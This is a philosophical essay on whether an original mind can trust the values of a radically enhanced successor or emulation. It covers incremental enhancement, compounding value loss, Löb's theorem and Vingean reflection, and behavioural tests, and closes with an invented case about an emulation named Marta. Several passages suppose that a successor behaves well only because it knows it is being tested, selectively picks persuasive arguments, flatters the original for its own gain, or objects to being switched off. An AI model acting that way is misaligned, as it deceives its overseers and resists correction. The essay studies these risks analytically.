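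Asking for the edit would not make it aspiration, even if Jane had first spent years trying to love music. Callard accepts that parents and teachers greatly influence people, but she says they assist a person's own activity rather than replace it. An edit that let Jane hear differences in pitch would also assist her, because she would still have to listen and find out whether she cared, whereas an edit that made her care would do that work for her. Many edits would fall between these two, and Callard allows for degrees of responsibility. She thinks a child from a musical family, with talent and plenty of free time, is probably less responsible for loving a piece of music than a child who had to struggle.

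An enhancement could therefore form part of an aspiration if the original already had some grasp of the value it was working towards, and if the enhancement gave it new abilities without installing the value. The successor would then have to learn about the value for itself, and could discover that there was nothing there worth valuing. However, most of the work would come after the enhancement, so if the original still existed beside its successor, it would have begun a project that someone else was finishing.

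People can also be responsible for a change in themselves without aspiring. Hartman objects that Callard's theory gives people no credit for strengthening values they already have, as when someone follows a plan to become more virtuous by their current standards. Most of us would say this person was responsible for the improvement. An original that valued patience and chose an edit to make itself more patient might deserve some credit too, even though it had not aspired to anything new.

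How the successor acquired its values is also a separate question from whether the original shares them. Suppose an enhancement weakened a successor's concern for animals, and engineers restored it overnight to exactly what it had been. The successor would share this value with the original, even though it had done nothing to recover it. Another successor might have spent years working towards a value that the original had only partly grasped. It could rightly call the value its own, but the original still would not fully share it.

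## Reaching a large gain through small steps

An original that cannot grasp the values of a vastly more intelligent successor might still understand a version slightly cleverer than itself. That version could understand a slightly cleverer one, and after a hundred such steps the total gain might be enormous. The chain would also provide intermediaries, which a single leap lacks. Each version could understand the next one and explain it to the previous one, like the bilingual readers the novelist relied on when she could not read the Japanese translation of her book.

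### Making a big decision smaller

Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, suggests dividing a big, life-changing decision into several small, reversible steps. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man could live with him for a while first. An academic offered a post in a country she has never visited could teach there for a term, then perhaps spend a year there with her family, before deciding. Ullmann-Margalit thinks this strategy is reasonable where it is available, but some decisions, such as having a child, can't be made on a trial basis. *Shahar Hechtlinger*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's conversation with a researcher who studies major life decisions, also includes incremental steps among the strategies for irreversible choices.

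Both of Ullmann-Margalit's examples are trials. A term abroad, for instance, lets the academic sample the life she would have if she stayed. The first of a hundred enhancements doesn't let the original sample the hundredth, just as learning to count to twenty gives a child little idea of what doing calculus is like. The closest equivalent to a term abroad would be a week of full enhancement followed by a return to normal, but if the change were rationally irreversible, the successor would probably refuse to return.

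Small steps might also make the change easier to predict. When someone makes an ordinary observation, a few of her beliefs change directly and the rest adjust to fit. In principle, she could have worked out the result beforehand if she had known what she would observe. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts this with a big decision, which changes so much at once that it resembles suddenly seeing a rabbit in a drawing that had looked like a duck. Enhancement in small steps might replace one such upheaval with a hundred predictable adjustments. But to predict version 100, the original person would have to know what every version along the way would learn, and be able to understand it.

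Small steps can also hide a big decision. Ullmann-Margalit calls it "drifting" when people make one modest choice after another and see only in retrospect that these choices determined the course of their lives. She cites Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming locked into a career, a marriage or a life of crime without ever having definitely decided on it. A cautious person who tests each step may look just like a drifter from the outside, but knows where the steps may lead and can still turn back.

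The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether each small step towards a transformation could be rational even if a single large one could not. Long romantic relationships suggest that it could. Smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, transforms nobody, but after decades together a couple may have changed in ways neither could have imagined. Few of us would call them irrational. Each step was rational given the person's beliefs and desires at the time, but the person who first smiled might still not have wanted the result. A couple can also grow far apart through small changes before either notices.

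### Enhancement over many generations

Agar argues that radical enhancement would replace people's standards of value and cut them off from their earlier lives, but he accepts moderate enhancement. Weak transhumanism, a position from 2023, starts from this concession. If one moderate enhancement is acceptable, a society that has grown used to it could add another, and so on, until its members had abilities we would call radical. Weak transhumanists call this "non-radical radical enhancement".

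A whole society takes these steps, about one per generation, and each generation votes on whether to continue. Before birth or in infancy, children receive some of the enhancements that earlier generations have accumulated. Doctors would measure each person's baseline at the age of two or later, and nobody gains more than a moderate amount over their own baseline. Suppose each generation's working memory is a fifth larger than the last's. After 25 generations it would be about 95 times as large as ours, but the people who had it would have grown up with it, and their parents' memories would be nearly as good.

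Weak transhumanists claim that small steps avoid three of Agar's objections. No adult would lose their values or their sense of who they are. People could still understand and enjoy the achievements of those slightly more able than themselves. And no group would be so far above its neighbours that it could claim a higher moral status and treat them as people now treat animals.

One objection is that a child of the last generation would receive a radical enhancement all at once. Weak transhumanists reply that a young child has only a rudimentary identity, and that people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. Another objection is that some people would refuse enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and would fall far behind. If they later changed their minds, weak transhumanists would let them catch up in one leap. Because their old identity might not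 survive, this would require a careful assessment, like the one some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. But a society should stop if its next available enhancement is a radical one.

Even moderate changes can make people feel unlike themselves, as some patients with electrodes in their brains have reported. Weak transhumanists answer that people who seek enhancement want their minds to change and can prepare for it, although they admit they have no data showing that this would be enough. Preparation might well make people more comfortable with the result, but it would also make their approval less informative, because people who had prepared to welcome a change might welcome it even if it had damaged their values.

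The scheme protects people from losing their values mainly by ensuring that nobody with settled values changes greatly. A woman in the first generation and her distant descendant could have entirely different values even though neither had changed very much. Weak transhumanists more or less concede this, accepting that enhanced people might take little interest in our culture, much as we take little interest in *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. They regard this loss as part of improving humanity, and they expect people to stop if things get worse. But each generation would judge what counted as "worse" by the values it had by then.

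An emulation that took all hundred steps itself would break this scheme's rules, because its total gain would be far more than moderate. It would also begin with settled values, so it would have much more to lose than an infant.

### How small losses compound

Suppose that each step preserves 99 per cent of whatever still remains of the original's values. After 100 steps, the share that remains is

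0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. The share falls below half at the 69th step. The same arithmetic applies if values either survive a step completely or fail. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting them, there is about a 37 per cent chance that they survive all 100.

Smaller steps do not solve this problem by themselves. A thousand steps that each lose a tenth of a per cent also leave about 37 per cent. Smaller steps help only if the loss per step shrinks faster than the step size, or if they make the losses easier to notice and repair.

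The calculation assumes that the losses are equal and independent, and that nobody corrects them. In practice, a small gain in ability might have a large effect on someone's values. For example, a slightly better memory might let a woman connect remarks her husband made years apart and realise that he had always lied to her. One loss might also lead to others, leaving less than 37 per cent. More would remain if the losses kept falling on the same few minor concerns. A value might also fluctuate instead of wearing away. If each step were equally likely to strengthen or weaken it by one unit, after 100 steps it would typically be about 10 units from where it started, rather than 100.

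Correction could make a large difference. If someone detects and reverses half of each loss, 100 steps preserve about 61 per cent. If they reverse nine-tenths of it, about 90 per cent remains. However, detecting a loss depends on which versions they compare. Suppose a test detects only losses greater than 2 per cent. If each version compares its successor's values only with its own, the test will never find a loss, because each step loses only 1 per cent. If it compares them with an accurate record of the original's values, the test will detect the loss at the third step.

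Someone must also want to repair the damage, and a version that has stopped caring about something has less reason to want to care about it again. A programmer who restored every value to its starting point would also undo changes that the original version's standards allowed.

### Why approval does not carry along the chain

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates the problem with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi, a pacifist, would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But a pill that made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill might seem worth taking for the same sum, since he could give the money to charity and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. He might be willing to take five of these pills and no more. But the man who decides whether to take the sixth will have only 95 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism, and will care a little less about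 losing more of it. If each version is comfortable with versions up to 5 per cent more murderous than itself, the series ends with a killer whom the first Gandhi would have done anything to avoid becoming.

A relation is transitive if, whenever A has it to B and B has it to C, A also has it to C. "Is taller than" is transitive, but "understands and approves of" is not. For example, people in one village may understand the dialect of the next village, whose inhabitants understand the dialect of the one after that, while people at opposite ends of the region cannot understand each other. "Has exactly the same final values as" is transitive, so a chain that preserved those values perfectly at every step would preserve them from beginning to end. "Has nearly the same final values as" is not transitive, so small changes at each step can add up to a large one.

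Someone who infers that a hundred acceptable steps must have an acceptable result makes the mistake behind the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it does not follow that a single grain is a heap. Weak transhumanists face this puzzle when critics ask which moderate enhancement would make the total radical. They reply that some cases are clearly radical even though nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies. Similarly, we can say that a successor no longer shares the original's values without being able to identify the step at which it stopped sharing them.

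In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. She calls him "Old Person" before the change and "New Person" after it. Old Person did not want New Person's preferences. If he had become boring a little at a time, he might have been content at each stage to move to the next, but Old Person would still have objected to becoming New Person.

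The original might instead rely on a chain of reports, provided the intermediate versions still existed. Version 99 would vouch for version 100, version 98 for version 99, and so on back to the original. But mistakes in the reports would compound too. If each report independently had a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 100 were right would be only about 37 per cent. Each version would also have to simplify what it had heard so that the version before it could understand, and the original might receive little more than an assurance that all was well.

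Gandhi could protect himself by fixing a limit in advance. For example, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five pills. The limit is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that people agree to treat as a boundary. An original could also limit the number of steps. But Gandhi knows how much pacifism each pill removes, whereas the original may not know how much each step will change its values. A friend enforcing the original's limit would also have to resist persuasion by someone much cleverer. Alternatively, the original could treat the first step as a decision about the whole series. If it expected each version to want one more step, it would ask whether it could accept where the series would lead.

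### The comparison with growing up

The best reply to these doubts is that people already go through such a series when they grow up. An adult is far more capable than she was at two, although she has lost some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. The two-year-old could not have understood most of what the adult cares about. Yet we do not think growing up is a misfortune, or usually call the adult a stranger to the child's values. Advocates of enhancement argue that any standard of continuity loose enough to include ordinary adults will also include people who become radically enhanced by similar stages. A stricter standard would exclude both, but failing to meet it could not be so terrible, because nearly every adult has already failed to meet it.

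The comparison is strongest when the change is gradual and each part of it has a reason. Imagine a girl who at eight loves her brother, hates unfairness and collects plastic horses. At forty she still loves her brother, she gets angry about the unfair treatment of people she has never met, and she has lost interest in the horses. Her idea of fairness has changed too. At ten she saw that equal shares were not always fair when one friend had missed lunch, and she could have explained this to her eight-year-old self. An emulation could do better in some ways. It could record its reason for every change, whereas adults forget many of theirs. It could also choose each step with more understanding than a child has, and add new abilities without giving up its memories or friends.

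But people may be unconcerned about growing up for reasons unrelated to shared values. A toddler's values are hardly settled, and adults mostly approve of what replaces them. So if nobody minds the change, that shows that losing values can be harmless, not that the adult has kept the toddler's values. An original with decades of commitments might mind losing its values a great deal.

Children also live among adults who have grown up themselves and can often tell when a child is going wrong. The first emulation to take the fiftieth step would have no one with that experience to notice its mistakes.

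Growing up also changes a person's values much less than a long series of enhancements would. If it consisted of 20 steps that each preserved 99 per cent of a child's values, the adult would keep about 82 per cent of them. Enhancement has no obvious last step, and after 300 steps of the same kind, only about 5 per cent of the original values would be left.

Parents and schools influence how children turn out, but engineers would have much finer control over each step. At each step, a company might offer whichever next version the original was most likely to accept. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing transformative decisions have any preferences to base them on. If the original formed its preferences about a step only when offered it, the company could influence them by how it described the offer. And if the order of the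 improvements determined whether the original became successor A or successor B, the company might be able to choose the successor and still have every version's approval.

### Judging the chain

The original can judge the arrangements that will produce the last version, even if it cannot judge that version itself. Similarly, the founder of a library can decide who will appoint the librarians, how they may change the rules, and who will be able to object, even though she cannot know what books it will hold in two hundred years and might not understand them if she could see them. The original can ask who will choose the steps, whether any version can refuse one or go back, and whether anyone will compare later versions with the original instead of only with their immediate predecessors. It might therefore have good reason to trust one chain of steps more than another, even if it understands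 their final products equally badly.

A good record so far would be some evidence in a chain's favour, but less than it might seem. Suppose 100 steps have gone well, as far as anyone can tell. If each step had a 3 per cent chance of corrupting the emulation's values, a run this good would still happen about one time in 20, so the original could not confidently rule out a risk of that size. At that risk, the next 100 steps would have only about a 5 per cent chance of going equally well. The later steps might also be more dangerous, because they would take the emulation further from any kind of mind people have experience of.

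## What the original can check without understanding the successor's values

Even a carefully planned enhancement may produce a successor whose values the original cannot understand. People often rely, usually rightly, on things they do not understand, such as aeroplanes and anaesthetics. Whether an original could be right to rely on its successor depends on what it can find out about the successor without understanding those values.

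### Trusting a stronger player

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, introduces the principle that nobody can predict exactly what a cleverer agent will do. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who, the article recounts, never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Chess provides another example: if you knew every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by copying it.

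Most people who played Deep Blue would correctly expect to lose, even though they couldn't predict its moves. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares considered how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that were far more intelligent. They called this Vingean reflection. The agent likewise has to reason in general terms, because it cannot work out its successor's actions in detail.

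Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both opponents, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

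This reasoning works because you know that Deep Blue is trying to win. Suppose a successor unexpectedly sells the original's house. If the original is sure the successor still cares about its welfare, the sale suggests that something is wrong with the house. Otherwise, the sale may suggest that the successor no longer minds where the original lives.

Let *p* be the probability that the successor shares the original's values. Let *a* be the chance that things turn out as the original wants if it does, and *b* the chance if it does not. Then the overall chance of a good outcome is

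p × a + (1 − p) × b

A successor of modest ability might have little influence either way, so that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. For a very capable one, *a* might be 0.99 and *b* 0.01. If *p* is 0.9, the extra ability raises the chance of a good outcome from 58 to 89 per cent. If *p* is 0.3, it lowers the chance from 46 to 30 per cent. The more capable the successor is, the more the outcome depends on whether it shares the original's values.

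Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves, which gave them what Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win. An emulation's engineers would know much less about its goals, because nobody designed the brain it copies. Arbital suggests that we can sometimes infer an agent's goal from results, if a simple description fits the consequences of everything it has done. But a means is often easier to recognise than a goal. If we found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could see that it was well designed without knowing what it was for. An original might likewise see its successor saving money and making powerful friends, which would be useful for almost any purpose.

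### Why a reasoner cannot prove its equal sound

An original might want to prove that its successor would act well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, modelled an artificial agent that tries to do this. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component suggests an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if it is valid.

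If the suggested action is to create a successor that works in the same way, the agent cannot check the successor's future proofs, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the reasoning we would like such an agent to use: the successor reasons as I do, and "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well".

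A formal system of logic cannot reason in this way about itself. Suppose a system could prove the sentence "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this would amount to proving that the system never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the result to every statement A:

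If a system proves "if A is provable, then A is true", it can already prove A.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine knows that the assistant uses the same logic, but when the assistant reports a proof, the machine cannot conclude that the theorem is true until it has checked every line.

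Weaver points out that programmers could fix this case by letting the machine act on anything it knows to be provable. But the fix does not cover every case. The machine might know that, for each future day, it could prove that its successor does no harm that day, and still be unable to prove that the successor never does harm.

Giving the agent more trust than logic allows is also dangerous. In what they call the procrastination paradox, Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. If it waits, it will be in the same position a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so waiting does no harm. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

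One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker logic than its predecessor's, so the predecessor can prove the successor's logic sound, but an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Another allows an unlimited series of successors, but each agent can trust its successor only on certain kinds of claim, such as that an AI system will not destroy the world by any given time. Weaver replaces provability with the weaker idea of being entitled to assert a statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that reasoners who make revisable estimates may not face it.

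These results need not worry an original too much, because people seldom need proof before trusting someone. A woman who relies on her memory has not proved that it is reliable. According to *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein and Soares worked, real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. But the problem may extend beyond proofs, since Fallenstein and Soares report that a system using probabilities ran into almost the same procrastination paradox.

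The bigger limitation is that their model already includes a measure of how good each outcome is, which the agent uses to judge its successor. An original would have to write down its values precisely enough to prove things about them, which hardly anyone can do. And a successor that reasoned soundly might still have stopped caring about the original's friends.

### A suggested link with aspiration

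An internet forum post suggests that Callard's work on aspiration could help here. On this view, someone who knew exactly how she would value good food after working to appreciate it would already value it that way, just as someone who could predict a cleverer agent would already be as clever. The writer also compares aspiration to the problem of getting a machine to learn what people care about. Callard argues that standard theories of decision and motivation leave no room for aspiration, and the writer suspects that AI researchers have unknowingly adopted the assumptions of those theories.

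This is a suggestion for research, not a result. The writer had watched an interview with Callard but had not read her book, and did not offer a theory. One commenter thought, and the writer agreed, that the hard part would be describing aspiration precisely enough to instruct a machine to do it, and then checking that the machine had done what was intended. Another commenter thought that some of Callard's problems came from philosophers' habits, such as assuming that every question has one right answer. This commenter also said that people already have a way to think about stronger minds. When they imagine playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, they just compare his power to win with their own, without simulating any moves.

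The two ideas also conflict. Fallenstein and Soares's agent accepts a successor only if it can prove that accepting it is at least as good by its present measure. But Callard argues that learning to value something new cannot be understood as satisfying the values one already has. An agent that strictly followed Fallenstein and Soares's rule would have no reason to aspire to anything, unless the new value also served its old ones. A theory that covered both ideas would need another way to tell good changes from bad ones.

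### What the engineers changed

Without such a theory, an original can still look for evidence, starting with how the engineers made its successor. In one of Chalmers's examples, engineers replace a brain with silicon circuits, 1 per cent at a time over 100 months. Each circuit responds to its inputs exactly as the piece of brain did, so the whole should behave as the brain would have. Someone could check this replacement piece by piece without understanding the mind the pieces make up. If the engineers then only ran the emulation faster, the original would have good reason to think its values were intact, at least at first.

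But enhancing a mind's abilities usually changes how some of its parts work, and its values may depend on those parts. Engineers might make no direct change to an original's love for its brother, but improve its memory so much that it vividly remembers every old quarrel, which could weaken that love.

Records of the procedure are therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. The original should be worried if the records show that the engineers rewrote the parts of the emulation that produce sympathy, but only somewhat reassured if they show that the engineers left those parts alone.

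### What the successor does

The original can also watch how its successor behaves in situations the original understands. Behaviour is better evidence of a value when someone without that value would probably have acted differently. A successor that visits the original's sick friend while others are watching might only want to look kind. If the friend has dementia and cannot tell anyone about the visits, a successor that still sits up with them night after night is much more likely to care.

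Simple situations are the easiest to judge. Arbital notes that in a very simple, closed domain we may already know the best way to play, so a cleverer player cannot surprise us. For example, nobody can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. Returning a lost purse is not quite so simple, but a more intelligent person would have little more to discover about it.

However, a much cleverer successor may realise that the original is testing it and behave well for that reason. Even if the successor were completely sincere about familiar things, the original still would not know what the successor valued among things the original had no concept for.

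It is also not enough for the successor to understand the original's values. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that people don't start objecting to contraception when they learn that sex is pleasurable because this helped our ancestors reproduce. A successor might similarly explain the original's values better than the original could, and predict all its choices, without sharing those values, as a biographer might. The original should pay more attention to what the successor does with this knowledge.

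### Reasons the original can check

Sometimes a successor can give reasons that the original could not have found but can easily check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is tedious, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them. Fallenstein and Soares's agent also relies on checking being easier than finding when it checks a proof from a component it does not trust. If a successor says that a charity is wasting the original's money and points to the entries in its accounts, the original can look them up without trusting the successor.

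This method works best for facts. If the successor says that something is worth caring about for its own sake, the original may have no simple check to run, as it would with a multiplication. The successor could still describe examples and comparisons, but it would choose which ones to mention. Out of a thousand true considerations, it might pick the twelve most likely to persuade the original and leave out the one that would have changed the original's mind.

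The original may also not know what to ask. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it difficult to instruct a superintelligent AI sensibly, even if it wanted to obey. Similarly, an original could ask only about honesty and money and miss the change that mattered.

### Agreement among successors

If engineers enhanced several copies of the original by different methods, and the successors all came to value the same unfamiliar thing, that value would be less likely to be an accident of one method. But the methods might share a fault. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that corrupts every successor in the same way, and that without it each successor has an independent 20 per cent chance of being corrupted. For simplicity, suppose also that faithful successors always agree, and that successors corrupted separately never agree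 with anyone.

A single successor then has a 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent chance of being faithful. If three successors agree, the chance that they are faithful is

(0.95 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.95 × 0.8³ + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

But if all ten successors agree, the same calculation gives only about 67 per cent. Without a shared fault, we would expect about two of the ten to go wrong independently, so unanimity makes a shared fault more likely. An original should be more reassured if most of its successors agree and it can find out what went wrong with the others.

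Disagreement may also be innocent, because two successors might have developed the original's values in different directions that it would equally have respected.

### When the original is still there

In Paul's main examples, such as becoming a vampire, the person who chooses does not remain to examine the result. An emulation could keep an unmodified copy of itself, and this original could question its successor for years and compare it with others. The original could also ask partly enhanced versions to interpret for it, although their mistakes could compound.

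Enhancing a copy first largely removes the worry that other people's reports may not apply to the original. A copy that began exactly like the original is the closest possible match, so what enhancement did to the copy is good evidence of what it would do to the original. The original can wait for this evidence before deciding whether to change, although the copy has to take the risk.

Engineers could also restart a copy stored before the enhancement. The copy would have the original's values, but it would remember nothing of the enhanced life, so it would be no better than the original at judging that life. If the engineers added the successor's memories, the copy might understand more but lose some of its old values. The successor might also object to being switched off in favour of its former self.

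Even if both exist side by side, the original still does not know what it is like to be the successor, and it may lack the concepts to understand what the successor cares about. Their coexistence can also make the successor's answers less reliable. Chalmers says it is natural to think that after a scan, BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends and DigiDave has no right to them. A successor in DigiDave's position might need the original's goodwill to get a share, which would give it a reason to say what the original wanted to hear.

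A much more intelligent successor may also persuade the original without being right. A brilliant barrister can win a weak case against a poor opponent, and the jurors may be unable to tell whether the evidence or the barrister convinced them. Because an emulation can be copied, the original can test for this. The successor could argue to one copy of the original that its new value grew out of the original's values, and to another copy that the new value was an accident of the procedure. If both copies were convinced, the original would know not to rely on its own feeling of conviction about this question. If only the first was convinced, that would be some evidence that the new value did grow out of the original's, unless the successor had deliberately argued badly to the second.

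### An interview about a mudflat

An invented case shows how these kinds of evidence might fit together. Marta is an emulation of a retired nurse who cares most about her brother, her former patients and telling the truth. Engineers have enhanced a copy of her, and this successor has spent a third of its earnings on a campaign to stop a company from dredging a mudflat. Marta asks whether it did this for the wading birds. It says it would have done the same if there were no birds. It cares about how the channels in the mud shift over centuries, and knows no human word for what it values in them.

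Marta asks what the engineers did. Their records, which a second firm has checked, show that they improved the copy's memory and its ability to follow many changing quantities at once. They did not edit its likes and dislikes directly. So probably no one gave the copy this concern on purpose, but it may still be a side effect that has nothing to do with Marta's own values.

She then asks how the concern is connected to her. The successor reminds her that she used to enjoy charting the rise and fall of a patient's fever. Marta remembers this and is moved. But if the successor had wanted to pave over the mudflat, it might have reminded her that she liked clean floors. It has all her memories and could probably have found a suitable one for almost any concern.

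Next, Marta asks about choices she understands. The successor says it would not let anyone drown to protect the mudflat. When a boat overturned there last winter, the successor called a rescue team, whose hovercraft tore up the channels. But it would let people at the harbour lose their jobs, and eleven already have because of its campaign against dredging. Marta would have let the company dredge.

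The successor tries to teach Marta what it sees. For a month it shows her maps of imaginary mudflats and tells her which it would protect. Someone else then draws twenty new maps, and the successor records its answers before Marta gives hers. She predicts sixteen of its answers correctly. By tossing a coin, she would do this well only about six times in a thousand. She has clearly grasped something about what the successor values, but she still does not care about it.

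Engineers have also enhanced two other copies of Marta by different methods. One of them cares about something similar in the way languages change, and the other thinks both concerns are silly. The first successor argues to one unenhanced copy of Marta that its concern grew out of hers, and to another that it did not, and it convinces them both.

Marta can justifiably conclude that the successor's concern is real and follows a pattern she partly recognises. The rescue is good evidence that the successor still puts a stranger's life before the mudflat. She also knows, without understanding the channels, that it cares less than she does about the harbour workers' jobs, at least relative to the mudflat. She cannot justifiably conclude either that the concern grew out of her own values or that the enhancement corrupted them. The successor's arguments and the story about the fever charts should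 hardly affect her opinion, and the other two successors provide conflicting evidence.

She could reasonably let the successor arrange her brother's care, provided it has looked after him well so far and she can visit him to see how he is. She would have much less reason to let it vote for her on the future of the harbour.
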